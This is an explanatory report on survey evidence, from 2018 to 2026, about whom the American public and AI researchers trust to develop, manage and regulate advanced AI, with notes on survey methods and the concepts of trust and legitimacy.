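# Whom the public and AI experts trust to control advanced AI

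## What it means to trust someone to control advanced AI

Since 2018, pollsters and academics have asked people which institutions they trust with artificial intelligence (AI). Their lists include technology companies, national governments, armed forces, universities and the United Nations. Most respondents are from the general public, but a few surveys cover AI researchers instead. The answers also matter for the future, because several companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most tasks, and one actor might build it well before the others.

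If a company in California, or the government of the United States or China, pulled so far ahead in advanced AI that it could set the terms for everyone else, it would be a single leader. Some people would accept its position and others would resist it. No single leader exists yet, so nobody can interview people who live under one. There are surveys about trust in the likely candidates, but how much we can learn from them depends on what the pollsters asked and whom they asked.

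Public acceptance could matter to a single leader for practical reasons. People who accept an authority tend to follow its rules without much enforcement. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a paper from the research organization RAND, that even well-designed oversight can meet political resistance without public support. Governments in other countries also have a reason to keep out the leader's inspectors or build a rival if their voters reject the leader's authority.

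Survey data exist for only some of the candidates. The best-covered governments are the United States, China and the European Union (a bloc of states, but one that makes binding rules on AI). *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, covers all three as well as respondents' own countries. American surveys also cover parts of the U.S. government, including the military and the intelligence agencies. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey that covered Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, along with "tech companies" as a class. Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, asked Americans in late 2025 about AI companies in general.

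The international candidates are vaguer. Zhang and Dafoe asked about the United Nations and an intergovernmental research organization, giving CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as the example. Sargent and colleagues included "a multinational partnership", which could mean an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or a jointly funded "CERN for AI". They also included a public-private partnership, where a government licenses the most powerful systems and companies help to run them. Some lists also include university researchers and independent experts. Neither group is a single organization that could take the lead, so they serve mainly as a comparison for the other candidates.

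### Four powers

Control of AI is an umbrella term for four powers, and pollsters usually ask about them one at a time.

- **Developing** AI is building the systems. Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in each actor "to develop AI in the best interests of the public".
- **Managing** AI is running the systems and deciding who may use them and for what. Zhang and Dafoe had a separate question on confidence in actors to "manage the development and use of AI". Sargent and colleagues, asking in March and April 2025 about increasingly capable systems, used the words "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?"
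- **Regulating** AI is making rules for those who develop and manage it, and enforcing them. Poushter and colleagues asked in spring 2025 about trust in each actor to regulate the use of AI "effectively".
- **Deciding whether** to build it comes before the other three. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed American adults about whether anyone should develop expert-level and superhuman AI. In June 2026 the think tank behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked U.S. voters on what conditions developers should build the most powerful systems.

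An invented respondent shows why it helps to keep these four powers separate. Dana is a pharmacist in Ohio. A university laboratory may discover a medicine, but a government agency that doesn't develop medicines decides whether she can sell it. She divides control of AI in a similar way. She has a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop it, since they publish their work and have little to sell, but she wouldn't want them to write the rules for their own field. She trusts the federal government to regulate AI but doubts that it could build a decent system itself. She would let a company manage the systems from day to day, provided inspectors had access. She trusts none of these actors to decide alone whether anyone should build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. These views are consistent, but if a pollster asked her only who should control AI and accepted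 one answer, that answer would be wrong about her views on most of the four powers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people rarely trust someone completely, and trust usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. A survey figure is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know what X was, and some questions leave it broad. For example, Anthropic asked whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. One respondent might have thought of a law in Congress, while another thought of a product decision inside a company.

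Questions about national leadership in AI measure something different from trust. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Someone may badly want the country to stay ahead of China and still distrust what its government would do with that lead.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

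In these surveys, trust is a respondent's stated belief that an actor will use its power over AI well or in the public interest. Trustworthiness is whether the actor would in fact do so, which opinion surveys do not measure. A company's popularity may not reflect how careful it is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a trustworthy actor must at least be competent to do what it is trusted to do and willing to do it. The wording of a survey question can emphasize one or the other. The word "effectively" in the Pew question on regulation emphasizes competence, while "in the best interests of the public" in the 2018 survey emphasizes motive. Zhang and Dafoe noted that they had covered only the public-interest side of trust and left competence, transparency and honesty for later work. A respondent who thinks the U.S. government is well-meaning but incompetent with technology could reasonably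 give it a high score on the 2018 question and a low score on Pew's.

The word "stated" in the definition of trust also matters, because what people tell pollsters may not match what they do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, that people may say they don't trust hospital consultants and still want their operations, and get cross when there is a delay. Similarly, a person could tell a pollster that she distrusts AI companies and then use a chatbot that evening. Using it doesn't prove that she trusts the companies, since she may have no better option.

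Legitimacy is a different idea, and it has two senses. Descriptive legitimacy is the extent to which the people subject to an authority accept its right to rule. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority has that right by some moral standard, whatever people believe. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) make the same distinction for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but call the descriptive sense "sociological".

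Players in a local soccer league trust a referee if they believe she will call the game fairly. She is trustworthy if she actually knows the rules and applies them evenly. She has descriptive legitimacy if the players accept her decisions as final, and normative legitimacy if she is entitled to make those decisions, for example because the league appointed her under rules the clubs had agreed to.

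Trust, acceptance of authority and the right to hold it are separate, and any of them can be missing while the others are present. Players often obey a referee they think is biased because they accept that somebody has to decide and that it is her job. If she had forged her license, she might still be fair, and every player might trust her and accept her calls, but she would have no right to make them. A single leader in AI could be in either position. People could accept a government's authority while distrusting it, or admire a company that nobody had authorized to set terms for the world.

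Acceptance adds to approval a willingness to comply despite disagreement. A player who accepts the referee's authority stops when she blows the whistle, even if he thinks the call was wrong. Buchanan and Keohane describe this as having a content-independent reason to comply, one that doesn't depend on judging each rule to be good. They think such support may last longer than support from self-interest, because interests shift with circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber similarly held that belief in a social order makes it more stable than habit or self-interest can.

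The questions above ask about confidence and trust, not whether respondents would go along with a decision they disliked. Inferring descriptive legitimacy from the answers requires a further argument, and inferring normative legitimacy requires a moral argument.

### Reading the survey figures

A **rating question** has respondents score each actor separately, so several actors can score high, or all can score low. Zhang and Dafoe used a four-point scale from "a great deal of confidence" to "no confidence", plus an "I don't know" option. Analysts often count anyone who chose either of the top two points as trusting the actor, which hides the difference between strong and lukewarm support.

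A **forced-choice question** asks respondents to pick one actor or one side from a list. Sargent and colleagues used one whose options were the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, the two kinds of partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The shares must add up to 100%, so an actor's share depends on who else is on the list. The format also measures preference rather than strength of trust, because a person who distrusts everyone can still pick the actor she minds least. A question's format can by itself change which actor appears most trusted, and so can its wording.

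It also matters how the pollster found the respondents. In a **probability sample**, every person in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Pew builds its American panel this way, by mailing letters to randomly drawn home addresses and inviting the adult with the next birthday. An **opt-in online panel** consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The polling firm YouGov supplied respondents to both Zhang and Dafoe and Anthropic from its own panel of members. For Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, it interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 who best matched a random sample of American adults on gender, age, race and education. For Anthropic, it set quotas, or target numbers of respondents from each group, within every state.

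Most studies in this field don't use probability samples. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, examined the sampling methods of 112 studies in a database covering 2014 to 2023 and found that only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used online samples with quotas or some other adjustment, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. Even with random recruitment, response rates can be low. The rate for the American part of Pew's March 2025 survey on regulating AI was 3% after accounting for people who ignored the recruitment letter, declined to join or later dropped out.

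Nearly all serious pollsters use **weighting**, which makes some answers count for more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If 40% of a sample went to college but only 30% of the population did, each graduate's answer counts as 0.75 and each non-graduate's as about 1.17. Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster measures. People who enjoy answering surveys online may be friendlier to technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education won't remove that difference. Pew also weights by how often people use the internet, which should help on questions about AI. Anthropic weighted its sample by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

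The **margin of error** is how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. Pew's American survey of March 2025 had 3,605 respondents and a margin of plus or minus 1.9 percentage points at the usual 95% level. If Pew repeated the survey many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 1.9 points of what it would find by asking everyone in the same way. For a simple random sample and an answer that half the respondents give, the margin is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size, or 1.6 points for 3,605 people. Pew's figure is higher because weighting reduces precision somewhat.

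The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. In Anthropic's sample of 51,993 people, it is 0.6 points for the whole country and 9.1 points for Wyoming. In the 2018 survey, each respondent rated only five of fifteen actors on each question, so about 670 people rated each actor, and the margin was close to four points even before weighting. Gaps of a point or two between actors in that survey mean very little. The margin also leaves out errors from a slanted question or an unrepresentative panel. For an opt-in panel, calculating the margin means assuming that matching and weighting have made the members resemble everyone else.

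The **median across countries**, used in international surveys, is the middle value when countries are ranked by their results. If five countries showed 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 90% trusting some actor, the median would be 40%. Each country counts once, so Greece carries the same weight as India in Pew's 25-country median. The median therefore describes a typical country on the list, not the share of the world's people who hold a view. It also depends on which countries are surveyed. Pew's 25 include the United States and nine members of the European Union, but not China.

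## Whom Americans and AI researchers trusted in 2018 and 2019

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the American public in June 2018. In September 2019, they and four colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compares the two groups' answers. Both surveys took place at least three years before ChatGPT was released, so they record past opinion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, misdates the American survey to 2020, the year the paper about it was published.

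### The American public in June 2018

Before answering, respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, chosen at random from a list of fourteen that included blocking spam, translating languages and diagnosing skin cancer. Their answers therefore concern the AI of 2018, not advanced AI.

Respondents then answered each of the two confidence questions, on developing AI and on managing it, about five randomly chosen actors. They could hover over an unfamiliar name, such as CERN, to read a one-sentence description. The two lists of actors differed because Zhang and Dafoe thought some actors suited only one of the questions. Their paper gives fifteen actors for each question, but *Appendix B*, which contains the survey's published questionnaire and answer tables, has fifteen for developing and thirteen for managing. About 770 people rated each actor on managing, which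 is consistent with a list of thirteen.

The table below sums the weighted figures from *Appendix B* for "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence. A dash means the actor was not on that list.

| Actor | Develop AI (%) | Manage AI (%) | "I don't know" (%), develop / manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | – | 15 / – |
| U.S. military | 49 | – | 12 / – |
| "Tech companies" | 44 | 42 | 12 / 13 |
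| Microsoft | 44 | 38 | 11 / 15 |
| Intergovernmental research organization (e.g., CERN) | 41 | 37 | 19 / 18 |
| Amazon | 40 | 35 | 12 / 15 |
| Non-profit research organization (e.g., OpenAI) | 40 | – | 23 / – |
| Google | 39 | 33 | 13 / 14 |
| Partnership on AI | – | 39 | – / 19 |
| Non-government scientific organization (e.g., AAAI) | – | 38 | – / 21 |
| National Security Agency | 38 | – | 13 / – |
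| Apple | 37 | 33 | 14 / 14 |
| FBI | 35 | – | 12 / – |
| CIA | 35 | – | 13 / – |
| NATO | 30 | – | 21 / – |
| U.S. civilian government | 30 | – | 14 / – |
| United Nations | – | 29 | – / 13 |
| International organizations (e.g., UN, EU) | – | 28 | – / 15 |
| U.S. federal government | – | 27 | – / 13 |
| U.S. state governments | – | 27 | – / 12 |
| Facebook | 19 | 21 | 13 / 13 |

The Partnership on AI is an association of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, and the AAAI is a scientific society for AI researchers. Zhang and Dafoe report trust in tech companies to manage AI at 41% and trust in the federal government at 26%. Each figure is one point lower than the sum of the published answers.

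Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the military to develop AI, but no actor had the confidence of a clear majority. University researchers came closest, at 50.15% before rounding. Yet 82% of the same respondents agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management (the wording varied at random).

Nearly half of respondents (49%) had confidence in the U.S. military to develop AI, but only 30% had confidence in the civilian government. The military's rating may have had little to do with AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that in another survey of the time, 83% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's interest. The list of institutions for managing AI did not include the military, so the 49% does not show that Americans in 2018 wanted it to decide how others could use AI.

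With this wording, Americans trusted the United Nations (29%) and the federal government (27%) about equally to manage AI, and had little confidence in either. About a third had no confidence at all in the United Nations, and a similar share had none in the federal government. Neither list contained a foreign government, so the survey doesn't show how Americans would have rated, say, China or the United Kingdom.

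Respondents rated companies above civilian government on both questions, but they rated "tech companies" higher than most of the individual companies. On developing AI, the five named firms averaged 36%, compared with 44% for "tech companies". Facebook accounts for much of the difference. It had the lowest rating of any actor on both lists, and 41% had no confidence in it to develop AI. The interviews took place two months after Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data. The scandal can't fully explain Facebook's low rating, because Zhang and Dafoe had already found much lower confidence in Facebook than in other actors in a small pilot survey in July 2017.

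Seven actors appeared on both lists, and all but Facebook scored lower on managing AI than on developing it. The drops ranged from about three to six points, and most are too small to mean much alone. But the fact that all six scores fell suggests that some respondents were a little more willing to let a company or laboratory build AI than to let it decide how people use it.

#### "I don't know"

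Between 11% and 15% of respondents chose "I don't know" for most well-known actors, including the military, the federal government and the big companies. The share was higher for less familiar bodies, at 23% for a non-profit such as OpenAI, 21% for NATO and for a scientific society such as the AAAI, and 18% to 19% for the Partnership on AI and a CERN-like organization.

Respondents who gave no opinion lower an actor's share even though they expressed no distrust, and leaving them out changes the order. Among people with an opinion, 52% had confidence in the OpenAI-type non-profit to develop AI and 51% had confidence in tech companies, whereas the non-profit trails by five points when everyone is counted. University researchers rise to 59% and the military to 56%. On managing AI, the Partnership on AI, the AAAI-type society and tech companies are all at 48%.

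The full share is the better guide to how many people would have welcomed an actor's role in 2018. The share among those with an opinion may better predict how an obscure body would fare once it became known, but only if people who had never heard of it would come to think like those who had. Being well known can also reduce trust, and Facebook, which respondents knew well, came last.

#### Trust in the actors and support for the technology

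Among respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. In earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who trusted the institutions behind the technology tended to accept it more, so one would expect people who trusted AI developers to be more likely to support developing AI.

Zhang and Dafoe looked for the same pattern with regression, estimating how support for developing AI varied with trust while holding traits such as age, income and party constant. They measured support on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) and tested trust in corporate, international and U.S. government actors, first to develop AI and then to manage it. All six estimates fell between −0.03 and 0.02, and none differed reliably from zero, so trust in these actors did not help predict support for developing AI in this sample.

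This analysis was exploratory and had not been planned in advance, and a null result from one survey is weak evidence that no link exists. The result may reflect the survey's examples of AI, which were mostly conveniences. A person can want better spam filters without having confidence in Google. People would find it harder to ignore who controls systems that might outperform them at nearly everything. Still, the 2018 result is a good reason not to treat support for AI as a sign of trust in those who build it, or distrust of the builders as opposition to the technology.

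### AI researchers in autumn 2019

Between September 16 and October 13, 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it. One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card.

The sample was large for its time but not representative of people who work on AI. The two conferences lean toward theoretical machine learning, and engineers who build products publish there less often. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, and their work was cited less. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents.

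Respondents were asked to imagine organizations "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and say how much they trusted each one "to do so in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five randomly chosen actors from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust").

Zhang and colleagues say they had respondents take an actor's power as given because they wanted to measure whether people expected the actor to behave with good will and integrity. The question doesn't define advanced AI, and "strongly shape" describes less power than setting terms for everyone else. Still, the question is closer to the case of a single leader than the 2018 wording, which left respondents to imagine each actor with the power it already had.

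Researchers gave their highest scores to scientific and international bodies. Intergovernmental research organizations such as CERN averaged 2.08, and non-governmental scientific associations also scored above 2. The European Union averaged 1.98, the Partnership on AI 1.89 and the UN 1.74. The EU's lead over the UN is probably not due to chance, since a gap that large would appear only about one time in a hundred if researchers trusted the two equally. Some respondents may have been rating both European universities and the EU's government, because the survey's designers meant the term to cover both.

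Researchers gave ten companies an average trust score of 0.98, or about "not too much trust", but scores varied widely. OpenAI, DeepMind (a laboratory owned by Google's parent company), Google and Microsoft scored relatively high. Facebook scored lowest among the American technology companies, as it had with the public. Researchers trusted the Chinese firms Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba less than every listed American company except Facebook.

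Researchers gave governments low trust scores, and they trusted the military of the country where they worked even less than its government. The U.S. military averaged 0.73, but only researchers working in the United States rated it, because the survey asked about the U.S. and Chinese militaries only among researchers working in those respective countries.

Zhang and colleagues note that the most trusted organizations had a fairly small role in developing and managing AI. The EU, for example, had not yet passed its AI Act in 2019, and CERN does particle physics. People may have trusted these organizations partly because a body with little power over a technology has had few chances to misuse it or disappoint anyone. The "CERN-like" organization was also hypothetical, and a real one with money, staff and control over advanced AI might not be trusted as much.

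#### Where researchers had studied

The researchers' trust in Chinese and Western actors varied with the country where they earned their undergraduate degree. Those who had studied in the United States trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and the three Chinese companies significantly less than those who had studied in China did.

Researchers with Chinese degrees gave both Chinese and Western companies higher trust scores than American-educated researchers did, with a smaller gap between the two groups of companies. National loyalty alone would predict lower trust in Western companies, so something else probably contributed, perhaps a friendlier view of technology companies in general.

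The country of undergraduate study is only a rough stand-in for nationality, and many of these people had since moved abroad. So few respondents were doing research in China that Zhang and colleagues dropped those respondents' ratings of the two militaries from the main comparison. The survey provides little evidence about what AI researchers inside China thought. This is a serious gap, since China is one of the most likely places for a single leader to emerge.

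#### Why the military scored so low

Other questions in Zhang and colleagues' survey help explain the military's score. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Opposition was mostly to particular uses rather than to all work for the armed forces.

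Some expected to act on these views, with 31% of researchers saying they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. People don't always do what they predict, but there was a recent precedent for employee protest. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it. Low trust among researchers matters in a practical way that low trust among the public does not, because a military that wants advanced AI needs some of these researchers to build it.

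### Comparing the two groups

Zhang and colleagues converted the public's answers to the same 0 to 3 scale, and the table compares the two groups' averages. For two rows, their text does not give a single figure for the public, so the values marked "about" are averages calculated from *Appendix B*, excluding "I don't know" answers.

| Actor | Researchers, 2019 | U.S. public, 2018 | What the public rated |
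|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental research organizations | 2.08 | about 1.4 | Developing and managing |
| European Union | 1.98 | No separate rating | – |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 | Managing |
| Companies | 0.98 (ten named firms) | about 1.4 ("tech companies") | Developing and managing |
| U.S. military | 0.73 (U.S.-based researchers) | 1.56 | Developing |

The UN's mean rating of 1.74 is between "not too much trust" (1) and "a fair amount" (2), and nearer to the second. Very different sets of answers could produce that mean. If 74 of 100 researchers chose 2 and 26 chose 1, about three-quarters would have moderate trust in the UN. If 58 chose 3 and 42 chose 0, the mean would be the same, but the field would be split between people with strong trust and people with none. With whole-number answers, the share choosing 2 or 3 could be anything from 37% to 87%, so it would be wrong to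 report from the mean alone that "most AI researchers trust the UN."

A mean also treats the steps on the scale as equal, so moving from no trust to a little counts the same as moving from a fair amount to a great deal. The mean depends, too, on how "I don't know" answers are handled. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the overall average, which pulls every actor's score toward that average. The effect here is small. Dropping the answers instead gives the military a public score of 1.59 and the UN 1.04.

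Averages are more useful for comparing actors or groups, and the differences here are large. On a scale that spans three points, researchers' average score for the UN was 0.68 points higher than the public's, and their average for the U.S. military was 0.83 points lower. The public had more confidence in the U.S. military than in the UN, while researchers trusted the UN much more than the U.S. military.

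#### How far the gap is real

The two groups answered different questions. The public read about spam filters and similar technologies, then rated their "confidence" in an actor to develop or manage AI. Researchers were asked to imagine that an actor already had a strong influence over advanced AI, and to rate their "trust" in that actor.

That assumption might have raised the score of an actor that people thought well-meaning but weak, such as the UN. It could have lowered the military's score, since an army that strongly shapes advanced AI may sound more alarming than one that builds some AI systems. The wording could therefore have widened both gaps.

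Answers elsewhere in the two surveys clearly suggest that phrasing mattered. The public gave the U.S.–China AI race an average importance of 2.52 out of 3 as a problem for companies and governments to manage, while researchers gave U.S.–China competition 1.77. But the American respondents had just read a paragraph warning of an arms race and of catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons, while the researchers' version was about reducing risks from competition. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their phrasing partly caused the researchers' low score.

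Some of the 0.68-point difference in trust in the UN may also reflect nationality rather than expertise in AI, because the researchers came from many countries and the public sample was entirely American. A fair test would compare the researchers with the public in their own countries, or at least compare only Americans of similar age and education.

The difference over the military is better supported. The researchers' score of 0.73 comes from those working in the United States, so nationality is less of a problem, though many of them will have grown up elsewhere. The difference also fits the researchers' opposition to autonomous weapons and their support for Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. Wording might explain some of the 0.83-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

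The comparison of companies is the weakest because the researchers' 0.98 is an average over ten named firms, three of them Chinese, while the public rated "tech companies" in general. In the earlier American survey, people had rated "tech companies" more highly than most of the individual firms.

OpenAI changed between the two surveys. In June 2018 it was a non-profit, and respondents to the public survey saw it only as an example of "a non-profit AI research organization". In March 2019 it announced a move to a "capped-profit" structure, a hybrid of a company and a non-profit that could take money from investors. Researchers rated it by name that autumn. The 40% of Americans with confidence in a non-profit to develop AI were therefore not rating the organization that researchers placed among the more trusted companies. Neither result shows what people think of OpenAI today.

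### Surveys of researchers since 2019

No published survey appears to have repeated the 2019 trust question with AI researchers. Most later surveys of researchers collected forecasts, such as when machines will reach some milestone. A few included other questions about control of AI.

The largest of these surveys ran in June and July 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on a preprint server and analyzed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%. The survey did not have respondents rate a list of actors. In the nearest item, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting AI research priorities. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Asked how government funding should change, researchers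 were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare and education.

Those answers fit the low scores for companies and the military in 2019, but they measure something other than trust. A researcher can think that industry has too much influence over what gets studied and still trust Google more than any government. Only 3.9% named the concentration of power as the one thing about AI that worried them most.

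*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the same team's longer report from UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. It also found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", roughly meaning in debates over how people use AI rather than in decisions about how it develops. If that attitude is common among the people who build advanced AI, they may underrate the public's claim to a say in whether anyone should build it.

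Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) covered computer science professors at leading American research universities. They preferred a new federal "Department of AI" or a global regulator to Congress, the White House or the private sector. The professors were choosing who should govern AI, not rating whom they trusted. Still, their support for a federal department is slightly at odds with the 2019 results, in which researchers gave national governments low scores. Perhaps American academics distrusted elected politicians more than they distrusted the state.

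All of these samples lean toward universities. In the 2024 survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations. AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, so the university lean probably lowers the scores for companies. The researchers closest to building advanced AI now work mostly inside companies, and it is unknown how they would answer the 2019 question.

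## American trust in government and AI companies since 2024

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked the American public and U.S. AI experts the same two questions about trust, and in February 2026 it asked the public again. The questions covered only the U.S. government and U.S. companies, so the results don't update the 2018 and 2019 figures for the military, universities or the United Nations.

Pew Research Center published the first results in April 2025 in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel between August 12 and 18, 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August 14 and October 31.

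Pew asked how much confidence people had in the U.S. government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". It also asked how much they had in U.S. companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Unlike the first question, the second combines developing AI with part of managing it. Respondents could choose "a great deal", "quite a bit", "some", "not too much", "none" or "not sure". Below, "little or no confidence" means Pew's combined share for "not too much" and "none".

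### How Pew found its experts

No official list of American AI experts exists, so Pew compiled one from the names of everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of the conferences were academic meetings, such as NeurIPS, which the 2019 survey of researchers had also used. Others were trade events, such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, and two dealt with the ethics and fairness of AI. After removing people who lived outside the United States, Pew had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

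The first few hundred invitations got very few responses. Pew paused until the autumn term began, rewrote the invitation and tested offering a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people. It then offered the card in the main survey. In the end, 12% of the people on the list took part.

To qualify as experts, people had to live in the United States and confirm that their work or research related in some way to AI. This loose definition could cover a senior scientist at a leading AI company, a student with one published paper or a bank manager who gave a talk. Of those who answered, 40% were students, 66% worked at a college or university, 21% worked at a private company and 2% worked for a government. About three-quarters were men.

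Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the group's true make-up well enough to do so. It gives a margin of error of 3.1 points but says the results represent only the experts who responded. The 88% who didn't respond may have different views.

### Public and expert answers in 2024

The table combines the top two answers. The 2024 figures for both groups come from Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025), and the 2026 figures for the public come from Pew Research Center (2026).

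| Group and date | A great deal or quite a bit (%) | Some (%) | Not too much (%) | None (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U.S. government to regulate AI effectively** | | | | | |
| Public, August 2024 | 7 | 22 | 41 | 21 | 9 |
| Experts, August–October 2024 | 13 | 30 | 44 | 9 | 3 |
| Public, February 2026 | 5 | 20 | 41 | 26 | 7 |
| **U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | | | | |
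| Public, August 2024 | 8 | 24 | 39 | 20 | 8 |
| Experts, August–October 2024 | 16 | 27 | 39 | 16 | 1 |
| Public, February 2026 | 8 | 25 | 38 | 21 | 6 |

In 2024, 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies. For the government, the figures were 62% of the public and 53% of experts.

Pew Research Center found that 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The two groups' confidence in companies differed by only four points, which suggests that enthusiasm for AI does not come mainly from trust in the companies that build it. Similarly, in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, trust in various actors did not help to predict support for developing AI.

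The four-point gap understates the difference between the groups because more of the public were unsure. Among people with an opinion, about 65% of the public and 56% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies, and about 68% and 55% had little or no confidence in the government. Nine percent of the experts had no confidence at all in the government, compared with 21% of the public.

#### University and company experts

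Experts' views of companies depended heavily on where they worked. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Only about 210 of the experts worked at companies, so the margin of error for them is around seven points, but the 21-point gap is too large to be chance.

Fifty-six percent of university experts and 48% of company experts had little or no confidence in the government. Pew describes these views as similar, which is fair because it surveyed few company experts.

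The overall figure of 55% for companies therefore depends on Pew's mix of respondents. If the sample had contained only university and company experts, in equal numbers, the figure would have been about 50%. With mostly company experts, it would have been closer to 40%. The right mix depends on who counts as an AI expert.

Pew's survey can't distinguish between several possible reasons for the split. People inside companies may know about safety work that outsiders don't see, they may be reluctant to criticize their employers, or people who distrust companies may choose not to work for them. The "private company" group also includes people at firms that use AI but don't build it, so it is only a rough guide to opinion at the companies most likely to build advanced AI. Even in this group, nearly four in ten lacked confidence in companies.

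Pew's 2026 report covers only the public. The expert results are now two years old, and AI has changed a great deal in that time.

#### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

Both groups wanted more regulation from a government they didn't expect to regulate well. Pew asked in 2024 whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the public, 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". Among experts, the shares were 56% and 28%. The rest were nearly all unsure. (The text of Pew's report swaps the two groups' "not sure" shares, which were 21% for the public and 16% for experts.)

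These answers are consistent if many people doubted the government because they expected it to do too little. One expert at a nonprofit, whom Pew interviewed separately, worried that heavy regulation would leave the country behind but added that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild". A low score on Pew's regulation question could come from someone who thinks officials don't understand AI, someone who thinks companies have captured them, or someone who fears they will overreach, so it doesn't by itself show opposition to regulation.

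### What changed by February 2026

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23, 2026, repeating two questions from 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published that June, reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both years.

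Each survey has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the margin on the change between them is a little over two points. The five-point rise in the share with little or no confidence in the government is therefore probably real. The rise was entirely among people with no confidence at all, who went from 21% to 26%, while the share with "not too much" confidence stayed at 41%.

Confidence in AI companies didn't improve even though more people were using their products. About a third of adults had used a chatbot in August 2024, and about half used one in February 2026. Pew changed the wording of that question slightly, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it.

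#### The parties changed places

Views within each party moved much more than the national figures. The table gives the share of each party with little or no confidence. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as part of it.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | August 2024 (%) | February 2026 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70 | 61 | −9 |
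| | Democrats | 54 | 74 | +20 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59 | 65 | +6 |

In 2024, Republicans had less confidence in the government on AI than Democrats did. By 2026 Democrats had less, and the share of Democrats lacking confidence had risen by 20 points. The parties' confidence in companies was almost identical in 2024 but differed by 12 points in 2026. The national figure for companies stayed at 59% because the parties moved in opposite directions and the shifts roughly canceled out.

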